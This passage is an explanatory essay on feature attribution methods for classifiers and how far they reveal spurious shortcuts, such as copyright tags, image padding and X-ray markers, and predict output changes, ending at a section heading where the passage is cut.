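# Whether feature attributions can reveal spurious correlations and predict how a model's output will change

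## What feature attributions are and the two uses in question

A feature attribution gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a score for how much it mattered to one particular output. The model is often a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. For example, an image classifier for knee X-rays takes in pixel values, computes a number for each class ("arthritis", "no arthritis") and returns the class with the highest number. Its input features are the pixels. The features are table columns such as income or credit score in a model that rates loan applications, and words in a text model.

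Many classifiers are neural networks, and a person can rarely tell from a network's weights, which may number in the millions, why it classified an X-ray as showing arthritis. Researchers therefore compute post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the model is trained. Some rank the training examples that most influenced an output. Others measure how strongly an output depends on a human concept such as "striped". Feature attributions score the parts of the input itself. For an image, the scores are usually drawn as an attribution map, a second image of the same size in which brighter pixels have larger scores.

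People use these scores for two disputed purposes. One is to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. The other is to predict how the output would change if a feature changed. Whether the scores are reliable for either purpose depends on what they measure, which varies by method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

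Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for the class of interest, $x_1, \dots, x_p$ are the features of the input $x$, and $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$.

### Scores from the neighbourhood of the input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with an easy case. If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p + b$, the size of each weight would show how important its pixel is. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum over the whole range of possible images. Very close to one given image, though, a weighted sum approximates it well, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score:

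$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

This method is called Gradient. A large value means a tiny change to the pixel would move the score a lot. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels at once, so the method takes very little compute.

Gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the slope of the score jumps around at scales too small to matter. They moved from one image to another that looks identical to a human eye, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply on the way, although the classifier gave the correct class throughout. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times over, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the average:

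$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_i)}{\partial x_j}, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues thought the maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and using more than 50 copies hardly changed them. They had no independent record of which pixels the network depended on, so they judged maps by whether the highlights fell on the object. A map can pass that test because it is accurate, or because it looks the way people expect.

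Guided Backprop produces even sharper pictures. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced it as a way to visualise what the higher layers of an image network respond to. It runs the same backward pass as Gradient except at the network's ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the method sets the value passing back through a unit to zero if the unit's activation was negative in the forward pass or if the value itself is negative. Because of this filtering, the result is no longer the derivative of anything, so we can't say definitely from a bright pixel on a Guided Backprop map what would happen if that pixel changed.

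Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the model as a sealed box and works with any classifier. The procedure, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) summarises it, is to sample inputs near the one in question, collect the model's predictions for them, and fit a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to those predictions. The coefficients are the attributions. For their mathematical work Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use a simplified version, in which the attributions are the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

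$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(\langle \beta, x' \rangle - f(x'))^2\big] + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here $x'$ ranges over the sampled neighbours and the last term keeps the coefficients small.

Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are local methods, meaning that their scores depend only on how the model behaves at or near the input. Anyone who uses them to predict the effect of a larger change has to assume that the nearby behaviour continues.

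### Scores measured against a baseline

Local methods can miss a feature's contribution when the feature is saturated, meaning that it has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a model of one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is the attribution, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

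Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to a missing comparison. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without that cause. A baseline represents the absence of the cause. It is a reference input, or a distribution of inputs, with which a method compares the input being explained. For images, the usual baseline is an all-black picture. Sarpong and Commey also list the average of the data, samples from the training set, and blurred copies of the image.

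Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, walks in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

The score is the feature's distance from the baseline times the average slope of the model's output with respect to that feature along the path. In the one-feature example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is ½. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

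Whether Integrated Gradients or Gradient is the right method for this example depends on what one wants to know. Gradient measures the effect of a small change to $x$ at $x = 2$, which is 0, while Integrated Gradients measures the difference it made that $x$ was 2 and not 0, which is 1.

SHAP reaches a comparison with the baseline by a different route, through the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. Lundberg and Lee presented it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) as a common measure that several earlier methods approximate. Start with the baseline input and switch its features, one at a time and in some order, to the values they have in the actual input. Note how far the output moves at the moment when feature $j$ switches. The average of that movement over all possible orders is the SHAP value. Bilodeau and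 colleagues write it as

$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\Big(f(x_{S \cup \{j\}}, X_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\Big)$$

where $S$ is the set of features that have already switched, $\mu$ is the baseline distribution, and the remaining features keep their baseline values $X$. The number of orders explodes with the number of features. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 of them, so in practice software samples subsets or blocks out whole groups of pixels.

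SHAP has two versions, which can disagree. The marginal (or interventional) version, used in the formula above, fills in the features that have not yet switched with values drawn from the baseline, regardless of the other features. The conditional (or observational) version draws only values that occur together with those of the features already in place. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are statistically independent. The difference matters when looking for shortcuts, because Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work in which the conditional version gives large scores to completely irrelevant features. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe the marginal version as the standard in practice, and "SHAP" without further qualification means that version.

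### Completeness, linearity and a model where everything works

Much of the reputation of Integrated Gradients and SHAP comes from properties that their inventors and others proved they have. Most of the later argument relies on two of these properties.

An attribution method is complete if the scores always add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline:

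$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

A method is linear, in the sense that Bilodeau and colleagues use, if it leaves features alone when the model leaves them alone. Suppose the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$. Then the attribution of feature $j$ must be what the method would give for the function $f_j$ by itself, with the other features out of the picture. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the same word for a differently worded condition, that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks equal the weighted sum of their attributions.)

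Together the two properties leave no freedom at all for a model of this kind. Linearity reduces the problem to one feature. Completeness then fixes the score of that one feature, because there is nothing else for the scores to add up from:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,f_j(X_j)$$

SHAP satisfies both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the original claim that Integrated Gradients is complete was slightly too broad. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete, because their scores do not in general add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average.

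A simple example is $f = 3a + 2b$, with $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The output is 7 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline by its slope, which gives $1 \times 3 = 3$ for $a$ and $2 \times 2 = 4$ for $b$. SHAP switches the features on in both orders. In either order, switching on $a$ adds 3 and switching on $b$ adds 4. Both methods give attributions of 3 and 4, which sum to 7, the change in output.

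Here the attributions predict what happens when a feature changes. Setting $b$ back to 0 lowers the output by exactly 4. Dividing 4 by the change in $b$, which is 2, gives a slope of 2, so each further unit of $b$ adds 2 to the output. Gradient gives the slopes 3 and 2 directly. Günther and colleagues add that for a linear model, the gradient and a single prediction determine the entire function.

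Even so, the person reading the scores has to know the baseline. If the baseline for $b$ were 3, its attribution would be $2 \times (2 - 3) = -2$, a negative score for a feature whose increase still raises the output. If the baseline for $b$ were 2, the score would be 0. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving the size and sign of attributions their meaning, but that meaning is always relative to the baseline, which a coloured map does not display. Smilkov and colleagues point out that when black counts as 0 and a method multiplies its map by the pixel values, the map for a picture of a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. For the same reason, Integrated Gradients with an all-black baseline would give a black tag on an X-ray a score of 0, however heavily the model relied on it.

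Once a baseline is chosen, nobody disputes the attributions for a linear model. People do dispute them for nonlinear models, which include the neural networks they want to explain. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows that two methods can disagree even on a simple nonlinear function. The model returns the smaller of two numbers, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the input is $(1, 3)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, while the Shapley rule gives each of them ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other, and both are defensible ways to share out credit.

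Neither score for $x_2$ reliably predicts how the output will change. Moving $x_2$ slightly up or down from 3 leaves the output at 1, as the score of 0 would suggest, but setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output to 0. The score of ½ matches neither outcome. Both methods were computed correctly, and each set of scores adds up to 1 as completeness requires, but the scores do not determine the effect of a particular change. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible enough models, complete and linear attributions can be no better than guessing at predicting such effects.

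### Changing the input and changing the world

Such a person wants to know about counterfactual model behaviour, which Bilodeau and colleagues define as the value of $f(x')$ for inputs $x'$ in which feature $j$ lies within some distance $\delta$ of its current value. The other features normally stay fixed. The question has to specify the distance because, as the example of the smaller number shows, the true answer can be quite different for a small change and a large one.

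How a model's output changes when someone edits an input is a fact about the model. If a model predicts whether a borrower will default, for example, one can enter a higher credit score, leave every other column alone, and see what the model returns. This doesn't show what would happen if the borrower actually improved her credit score. She might do that by paying off a card, which would change other columns too, and her real chance of default might change by more or less than the model's prediction, or not at all. Sarpong and Commey warn that reading attributions as causal effects is a serious mistake in high-stakes settings, because a causal reading requires assumptions about how the data came about. Their warning is sound for claims about borrowers and patients, but anyone who can run the model can check how it responds to an edited input without such assumptions.

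People draw such conclusions from attributions in settings where they matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in *Nature* by Liu and colleagues, who concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The question here is whether a near-zero score justifies inferring that changing a feature would change nothing.

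### Spurious signals

The other use of attributions is to catch models that have learned a shortcut. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as a feature of the input that encodes the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the process that produces the label. Its example is a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand, where the task is to estimate the patient's age. If one hospital treats mostly children, its tag predicts youth very well, and a network will learn to use it. No algorithm can certify that a signal is spurious, so someone who understands the task has to decide that the tag should not affect the answer.

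Whether a person finds such a signal may depend on what they already suspect. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting knee arthritis, ready for use in a hospital. The network relies on a hospital tag, but she doesn't know this, so the signal is unknown to her. If a colleague had warned her about tags, it would be a known signal, and she would only have to check for it. She could take X-rays with a tag, compute the attributions for the class associated with the tag, and see whether they highlight the tag. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may not think to look at images that contain one.

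The kind of signal matters too. Adebayo and colleagues call a tag or a pattern of stripes a visible signal and a blurred background a non-visible one. The second label is a little loose, since a person can see the blur once someone mentions it. But an attribution map shows only where the signal is, which is enough for a reader to identify a tag. When the map highlights a blurred background, the reader still has to work out that its sharpness matters, rather than its colour or scenery.

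The two questions are whether a person can use feature attributions to find a shortcut nobody told them about, and whether they can use attributions to predict how the model's output will change if a feature is changed.

Predicting how a model's output will change is part of finding shortcuts, because a model relies on a signal if its output changes when the signal does. Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance by taking images that lack a signal, such as a tag, and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. They then paste the signal in and count how often the prediction switches to that class. Bilodeau and colleagues also test whether the output responds when a feature changes, but their formal version moves the feature only within a set distance. Adebayo and colleagues add a whole tag or blur a whole background, so a result about one kind of change does not automatically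 apply to the other.

If an attribution leaves open whether the output depends on the tag, it cannot by itself establish that the model relies on the tag. It might still be a useful hint that prompts someone to edit the image and run the model again, even if such hints are wrong fairly often. But even if a method correctly reported the effect of every pixel, the engineer could miss the shortcut because she never looked at an image with a tag, or because she saw the bright corner and thought nothing of it. Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods they tested did not reliably reveal signals their users had no prior knowledge of, so a review of the shortcuts people have found with attributions should examine what those people already suspected.

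## Shortcuts that attributions have helped to find in practice

The best-known shortcut that researchers have found with attributions is a copyright tag on photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions, and researchers use the name for models that succeed through a shortcut.) One classifier was a deep neural network pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns small patches of an image into summary statistics and feeds those to a linear classifier. Average precision on horses, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks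 pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.6 out of 100 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier. These scores were almost equal and did not reveal that one of the classifiers was barely using the horse.

Lapuschkin and colleagues explained both classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output score back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$ to its activation:

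$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixel scores add up to the output $f(x)$ itself, with no baseline to subtract.

The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the dataset and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. They report that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

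Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse, but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits established that the classifier relied on the tag, which the map had highlighted.

The maps for boats revealed a similar shortcut. The Fisher vector classifier's scores were highest on the water in the lower part of the picture, and sails that blocked the view of the water got negative scores. The classifier labeled a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

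### Clustering the maps

The horse tag came to light because someone looked at the right map. A class may have hundreds of images, and only some of them contain the spurious signal. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps before a person looks at them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, spell out the mathematics of the clustering step. The procedure is:

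1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, usually all the images of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to one small common size, which speeds up the rest and makes the statistics more tractable.
3. Cluster the maps. Link each map $h_i$ to its most similar neighbours, with a weight that falls as the maps differ more, for example $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. Put the weights in a matrix $S$ and compute $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the total weight of each map's links. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give every map a short list of coordinates, and similar maps end up close together.
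4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated clusters, and inspect the images and maps in those clusters.

The investigator then has a suspect, and tests it by adding it to images or taking it away.

On the horse pictures, SpRAy produced four clusters. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. The remaining two both showed the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. Presumably the tag got two clusters because the clustering uses only the positions of the scores, and the tag's position in the shrunken map depends on the picture's shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy gives this summary "without any human interaction". The grouping was automatic, but a person still had to recognise the bright corner as a copyright tag and know that such tags have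 nothing to do with horses.

By then Lapuschkin and colleagues also knew about the tag, so finding it again was a weak test. The neural network provided a better one, because they had inspected its maps for all 20 classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong. The network accepts only square images, so the software that prepared the photographs padded them by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures, this padding is mostly smooth blue sky. When the researchers ran SpRAy on the aeroplane maps, the eigenvalues showed large jumps, and one cluster consisted of pictures that the network recognised partly by the padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

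The padding is the strongest case in this literature for using attributions to find unknown signals, because nobody suspected it until the attributions led to it. It also counts against the way most people use attributions, since experts who looked at the maps one at a time had missed it. Clustering revealed it by comparing the maps of many images. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets by feeding the coordinates from step 3 into programs that draw each map as a point on a plane, so that a person can browse the groups.

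### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 many research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the networks had learned to tell hospitals apart. The usual training set took its COVID-19 cases from one source and its other patients, who were healthy or had other illnesses, from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In their replica, 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital, and 408 positive ones came mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers. The groups had published instructions for building their networks but not the networks themselves, so DeGrave and colleagues trained hundreds of their own, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning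 models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*.

They had good evidence of a problem before they computed any maps. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from a Spanish hospital system. They ruled out some other explanations, such as a network with too much capacity or differences in how the two datasets defined a COVID-19 case. An earlier study had also found that networks for detecting pneumonia could exploit text on the images.

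DeGrave and colleagues made the maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative images from the training set. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as one would hope. Others highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, the image corners, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. In one positive X-ray, only the diaphragm stood out. DeGrave and colleagues say that such methods provably give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. The first part of this claim is too strong, because in the earlier example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, Integrated Gradients gives a score of 0 to a feature whose removal changes the output.

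DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays to test possible shortcuts that the maps had highlighted. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the pair they report in detail, the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only 4 of the 1,000 random swaps had a larger effect. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, more than with any random swap.

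The other test is more interesting because the suspected shortcut was less obvious. The maps highlighted the shoulders in positive images but not in negative ones, and the shoulders in positive images tended to sit at the upper edge. DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulder region of a negative image to the top corners. The log odds rose by 6.57, roughly a 700-fold increase in the odds, and the map now highlighted the shoulders. An investigator listing likely shortcuts would surely include text on the image, but might well not think of the height of the shoulders. The side markers and image borders, however, also differ visibly between the average images of each source, which anyone can compute without a model or an attribution. For the diaphragm and the heart, DeGrave and colleagues infer that the cause was how the patient stood, but they describe no comparable edit.

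They also trained a pair of networks to turn COVID-negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, but also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the transformed images to the opposite class. Because the networks changed these features together, this result confirms that the classifiers use at least one of them but doesn't show which.

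One of their results supports using attributions even when test data from a new hospital are available. Networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in new hospitals as in the old ones, so a COVID-19 classifier that used these features as shortcuts could pass an external test.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later paper on the same problem, describes classifiers that each detect one chosen property, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate the COVID-19 cases in a dataset from the other cases, a model trained on that dataset could use the property as a shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so an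 attribution map has no particular region to highlight. The detectors find only properties that someone has thought of in advance, and they test the dataset, so they don't show whether a given model used the shortcut.

### Missing failures and earlier suspicions

The tag, the padding and the X-ray markers were all real shortcuts, and attributions helped to find each of them. But to judge how far to trust a new map, we need to know how often maps miss a real shortcut and how often they point to one that doesn't exist. Case reports don't give either rate, because both kinds of error tend to go unreported. An engineer who sees nothing odd in the maps and ships a flawed model doesn't know that she has something to report. One who edits a highlighted corner and finds that the output stays the same has no reason to write a paper about it. Lapuschkin and colleagues are unusual in reporting that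 their manual inspection had missed the padding, and we know about that failure only because a later method found it.

How much the investigators knew beforehand also varies a lot from case to case. DeGrave and colleagues knew how the datasets were put together and had seen the performance drop. In the other famous example, researchers deliberately built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Only the padding case clearly matches that of the hospital engineer who doesn't know what to look for.

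In every confirmed case, researchers confirmed the shortcut by changing the input and running the model again. The maps served as hints about which edits to try, and how much work such hints save depends on how many edits a direct search would need.

### Removing objects without a map

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) searches for shortcuts directly, without using attributions. Its method, SPIRE, needs photographs in which annotators have outlined every object pixel by pixel, as in the COCO dataset of everyday scenes. To test whether a model relies on people to detect tennis rackets, SPIRE takes the photographs that contain both, covers the people with a grey box and counts how often the model's answer for "tennis racket" changes. The answer changed 63 per cent of the time.

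Plumb and colleagues repeated the test for every pair of objects that appeared together in at least 25 training images, about 2,700 pairs in all. For 29 pairs, the answer changed at least 40 per cent of the time. The model used dogs to detect frisbees, and dining tables to detect forks. It also used cats as evidence that there was no tie in the image.

A large grey box is unusual in a photograph, so the box itself, rather than the person's absence, might change the model's output. Unedited photographs avoid this problem, and in those the model detected 86.6 per cent of tennis rackets in pictures with people and 41.2 per cent in pictures without. Pictures without people may differ in other ways too, perhaps because the racket is smaller or lies on a shelf. But the two tests have different weaknesses, and in both the model detected fewer rackets when no person was visible.

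The list of 29 includes the model's reliance on people to detect toothbrushes, even though a person's presence does not help predict a toothbrush in this dataset. People appear in 54 per cent of all the photographs and in 54 per cent of those with a toothbrush. In a separate experiment, Plumb and colleagues built training sets with correlations of varying strength between 13 pairs of objects. For 5 of the pairs, the model showed little or no sign of using even a very strong correlation. A search for correlations in the data, such as the one the X-ray detectors carry out, can therefore miss shortcuts that a particular model uses and flag correlations that it does not rely on.

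Plumb and colleagues also show a photograph whose Gradient map might lead a reader to think, wrongly, that the model ignores the tennis player. The model no longer detected the racket when they removed the player, and it still reported a racket when they removed the racket and left the player. They picked this example to make a point, so it doesn't indicate how common misleading maps are, but reports of successful discoveries rarely include misses of this kind.

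SPIRE tests only objects that someone has labelled, and nobody had labelled the copyright tags or the padding. Attribution maps do not have this limit because they cover every pixel. Plumb and colleagues extended SPIRE to images of skin lesions with brightly coloured stickers, using a simple image-processing program to locate the stickers, but they already knew about the stickers from earlier work.

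Once a person has marked a pattern as spurious, SPIRE also tries to reduce the model's reliance on it. It adds and removes objects to create training images in which, say, rackets and people occur independently, then retrains the model's last layer. On COCO, this shrank the average gap in detection between pictures with and without the spurious object by 14 per cent and the corresponding gap in false detections by 28 per cent, so the model kept most of its reliance on these objects.

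### Work from 2026

Many other repair methods require information about which training images contain the spurious signal. In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy can supply this information. They compared five repair methods on synthetic and real images, with little training data and a very strong correlation between the signal and the label, because they expect these conditions in medicine. Four of the methods need labels for the signal. Delzer and Bender ran each of these once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy's clusters.

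They conclude that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images break the correlation. It works on easier cases, such as a set of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red. The maps of the zeros fell into two clean clusters, one for colour and one for shape. The horse tag was also fairly easy, because about a fifth of the horse pictures carried it and both groups were large enough to form clusters. If nearly every horse picture had carried a tag, the model would have been more likely to rely on it, but there would have been few untagged pictures for comparison.

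Delzer and Bender also found that repair methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, but this is weak support for attributions. The most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, expands the training data with edited images that flip the model's decision, which makes it closer to SPIRE than to a heatmap.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, published in August, start from a complaint about averages. If a model uses one shortcut in some images and another elsewhere, a single map for the whole dataset blurs them together. Their method compares three models: the one under audit, one that predicts a known attribute that might serve as a shortcut, and a reference model that learned the original task from data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. For each image they compute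 an attribution map from each model, divide it into a grid and rank the cells by their average score. Call the three rankings $u$ (audited model), $v$ (attribute model) and $w$ (reference model). They then remove from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear fit on $w$ can explain, and correlate the remainders:

$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \mathrm{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w})$$

A high value means that the audited model's scores fall in the same places as the attribute model's, beyond what the task alone would explain. Mapping each cell's contribution to this correlation shows suspected shortcut regions. A parallel calculation maps the regions that matter for the task. Achara and colleagues cluster the two maps together into what they call shortcut groups.

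Across five datasets, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions, and two types of network, attributions helped to find several groups of images within a dataset that had different error rates. An auditor could use these groups to choose which images to inspect first. Masking the task regions made the classifiers much worse, so the models do need evidence from those regions. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally reduced the differences in performance between subgroups, but because the two changes were made together, the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the suppression.

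Attributions play a larger role here than in SPIRE, but the auditor must name the suspected attribute beforehand, so the signal is already known. A high correlation also needs careful interpretation. Two models can use the same region for different reasons, and a cell can contribute positively because both models rank it lower than expected, as Achara and colleagues point out.

In September 2026, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes came closer to a test with a known answer in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They chose five target sounds and paired each with a companion sound that often accompanies it in real recordings, such as laughter with applause. For every pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that contained the companion and another on target clips without it. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly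 worse on clips without the companion. This happened for four of the five pairs, all except dogs and clocks.

To search for shortcuts, Bolaños and colleagues then cut each clip into segments of a tenth of a second, silenced random combinations of segments and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They trained a second model to predict the output from the pattern of silences, which gave an importance score for each segment. They kept the most important tenth of the clip and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models, which take in sound and produce text, described what remained. A text-only language model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts specific to that class. They kept a concept only if at least three of the six audio models supported it.

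| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Surviving concepts for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

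The pipeline identified three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, it produced "continuous sound", which a person could trace to wind by listening to the clips. One of the six audio models did identify the wind when Bolaños and colleagues looked at its output separately, so the attribution step had kept the wind audible and the description step had lost it.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms among the six classifiers without a learned shortcut, counting as a false alarm any concept that matched the companion sound. Someone who didn't know the companion sound would have had more concepts to suspect. For example, the concepts for applause without laughter included "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues trace the beep to music that breaks off abruptly and the explosion to an audio model misidentifying the applause. They suggest that such unexpected concepts may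 reveal further shortcuts, but confirming this would require another test on the classifier.

It is also unclear how much the attributions contributed. Every applause clip in the first training set contained laughter, and the language model had instructions to pick out sounds specific to the class. It might have named laughter from the complete clips, without any importance scores. The classifiers trained without the companion don't settle this, because their target clips had no laughter to describe. The dog clips are more informative, since they contained clocks and the pipeline didn't mention them, but that is a single pair. Running the same language models on randomly chosen segments would show what the importance scores add.

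## Experiments that plant a hospital tag, a stripe or a blur

Case reports give no error rates for attribution maps, but an experimenter who plants a shortcut knows in advance which models rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained some image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, trained others that did not, and compared the two groups' attribution maps. They also ran a user study, but the experiments described here use a formula for image similarity instead of human judgment.

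### Building models with a known shortcut

The main task was to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, from infancy to after puberty. The 12,282 training images came from a 2017 competition held by the Radiological Society of North America. The other two tasks were to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4, with 5,778 training images, and to tell ten dog breeds apart. Adebayo and colleagues used a small six-layer network and the standard 50-layer ResNet-50. For each condition, they trained five models from different random seeds.

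The researchers planted a signal by adding it to the training images of one class, which they call the aligned class, and then trained the network in the usual way. For the hand X-rays, the aligned class was pre-puberty. Every pre-puberty X-ray had a tag for the hospital "MGH" in one version of the training set, and a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the others.

A network might still ignore a signal of this kind, so they measured each model's reliance on it with a spurious score. Let $x$ be an image without the signal, $x^{+c}$ the same image with signal $c$ added, $\hat{y}$ the class that the model predicts, and $j$ the aligned class. The score is

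$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat{y}(x^{+c}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 untagged X-rays and puts 200 of them in the pre-puberty class. The condition $\hat{y}(x) \neq j$ excludes those 200. The experimenter pastes the tag onto the other 800, and if 720 of them switch to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Without the condition, a model that ignored tags would score 0.2 instead of 0, because 200 of the 1,000 images were already in the aligned class.

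Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The experiments leave out models with scores in between, although shortcuts in practice may well be of moderate strength. Plumb and colleagues found a moderate shortcut in the model that used people to detect tennis rackets, though they tested it by removing the people rather than adding them.

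A model labelled "normal" may still respond to a spurious signal. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their normal models could rely on some other spurious signal in the original images. The spurious score also counts only changes in the predicted class. If a tag raises a model's pre-puberty score without making it the highest of the five, the spurious score stays at 0 even though the tag changed the output.

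### Comparing maps from two models

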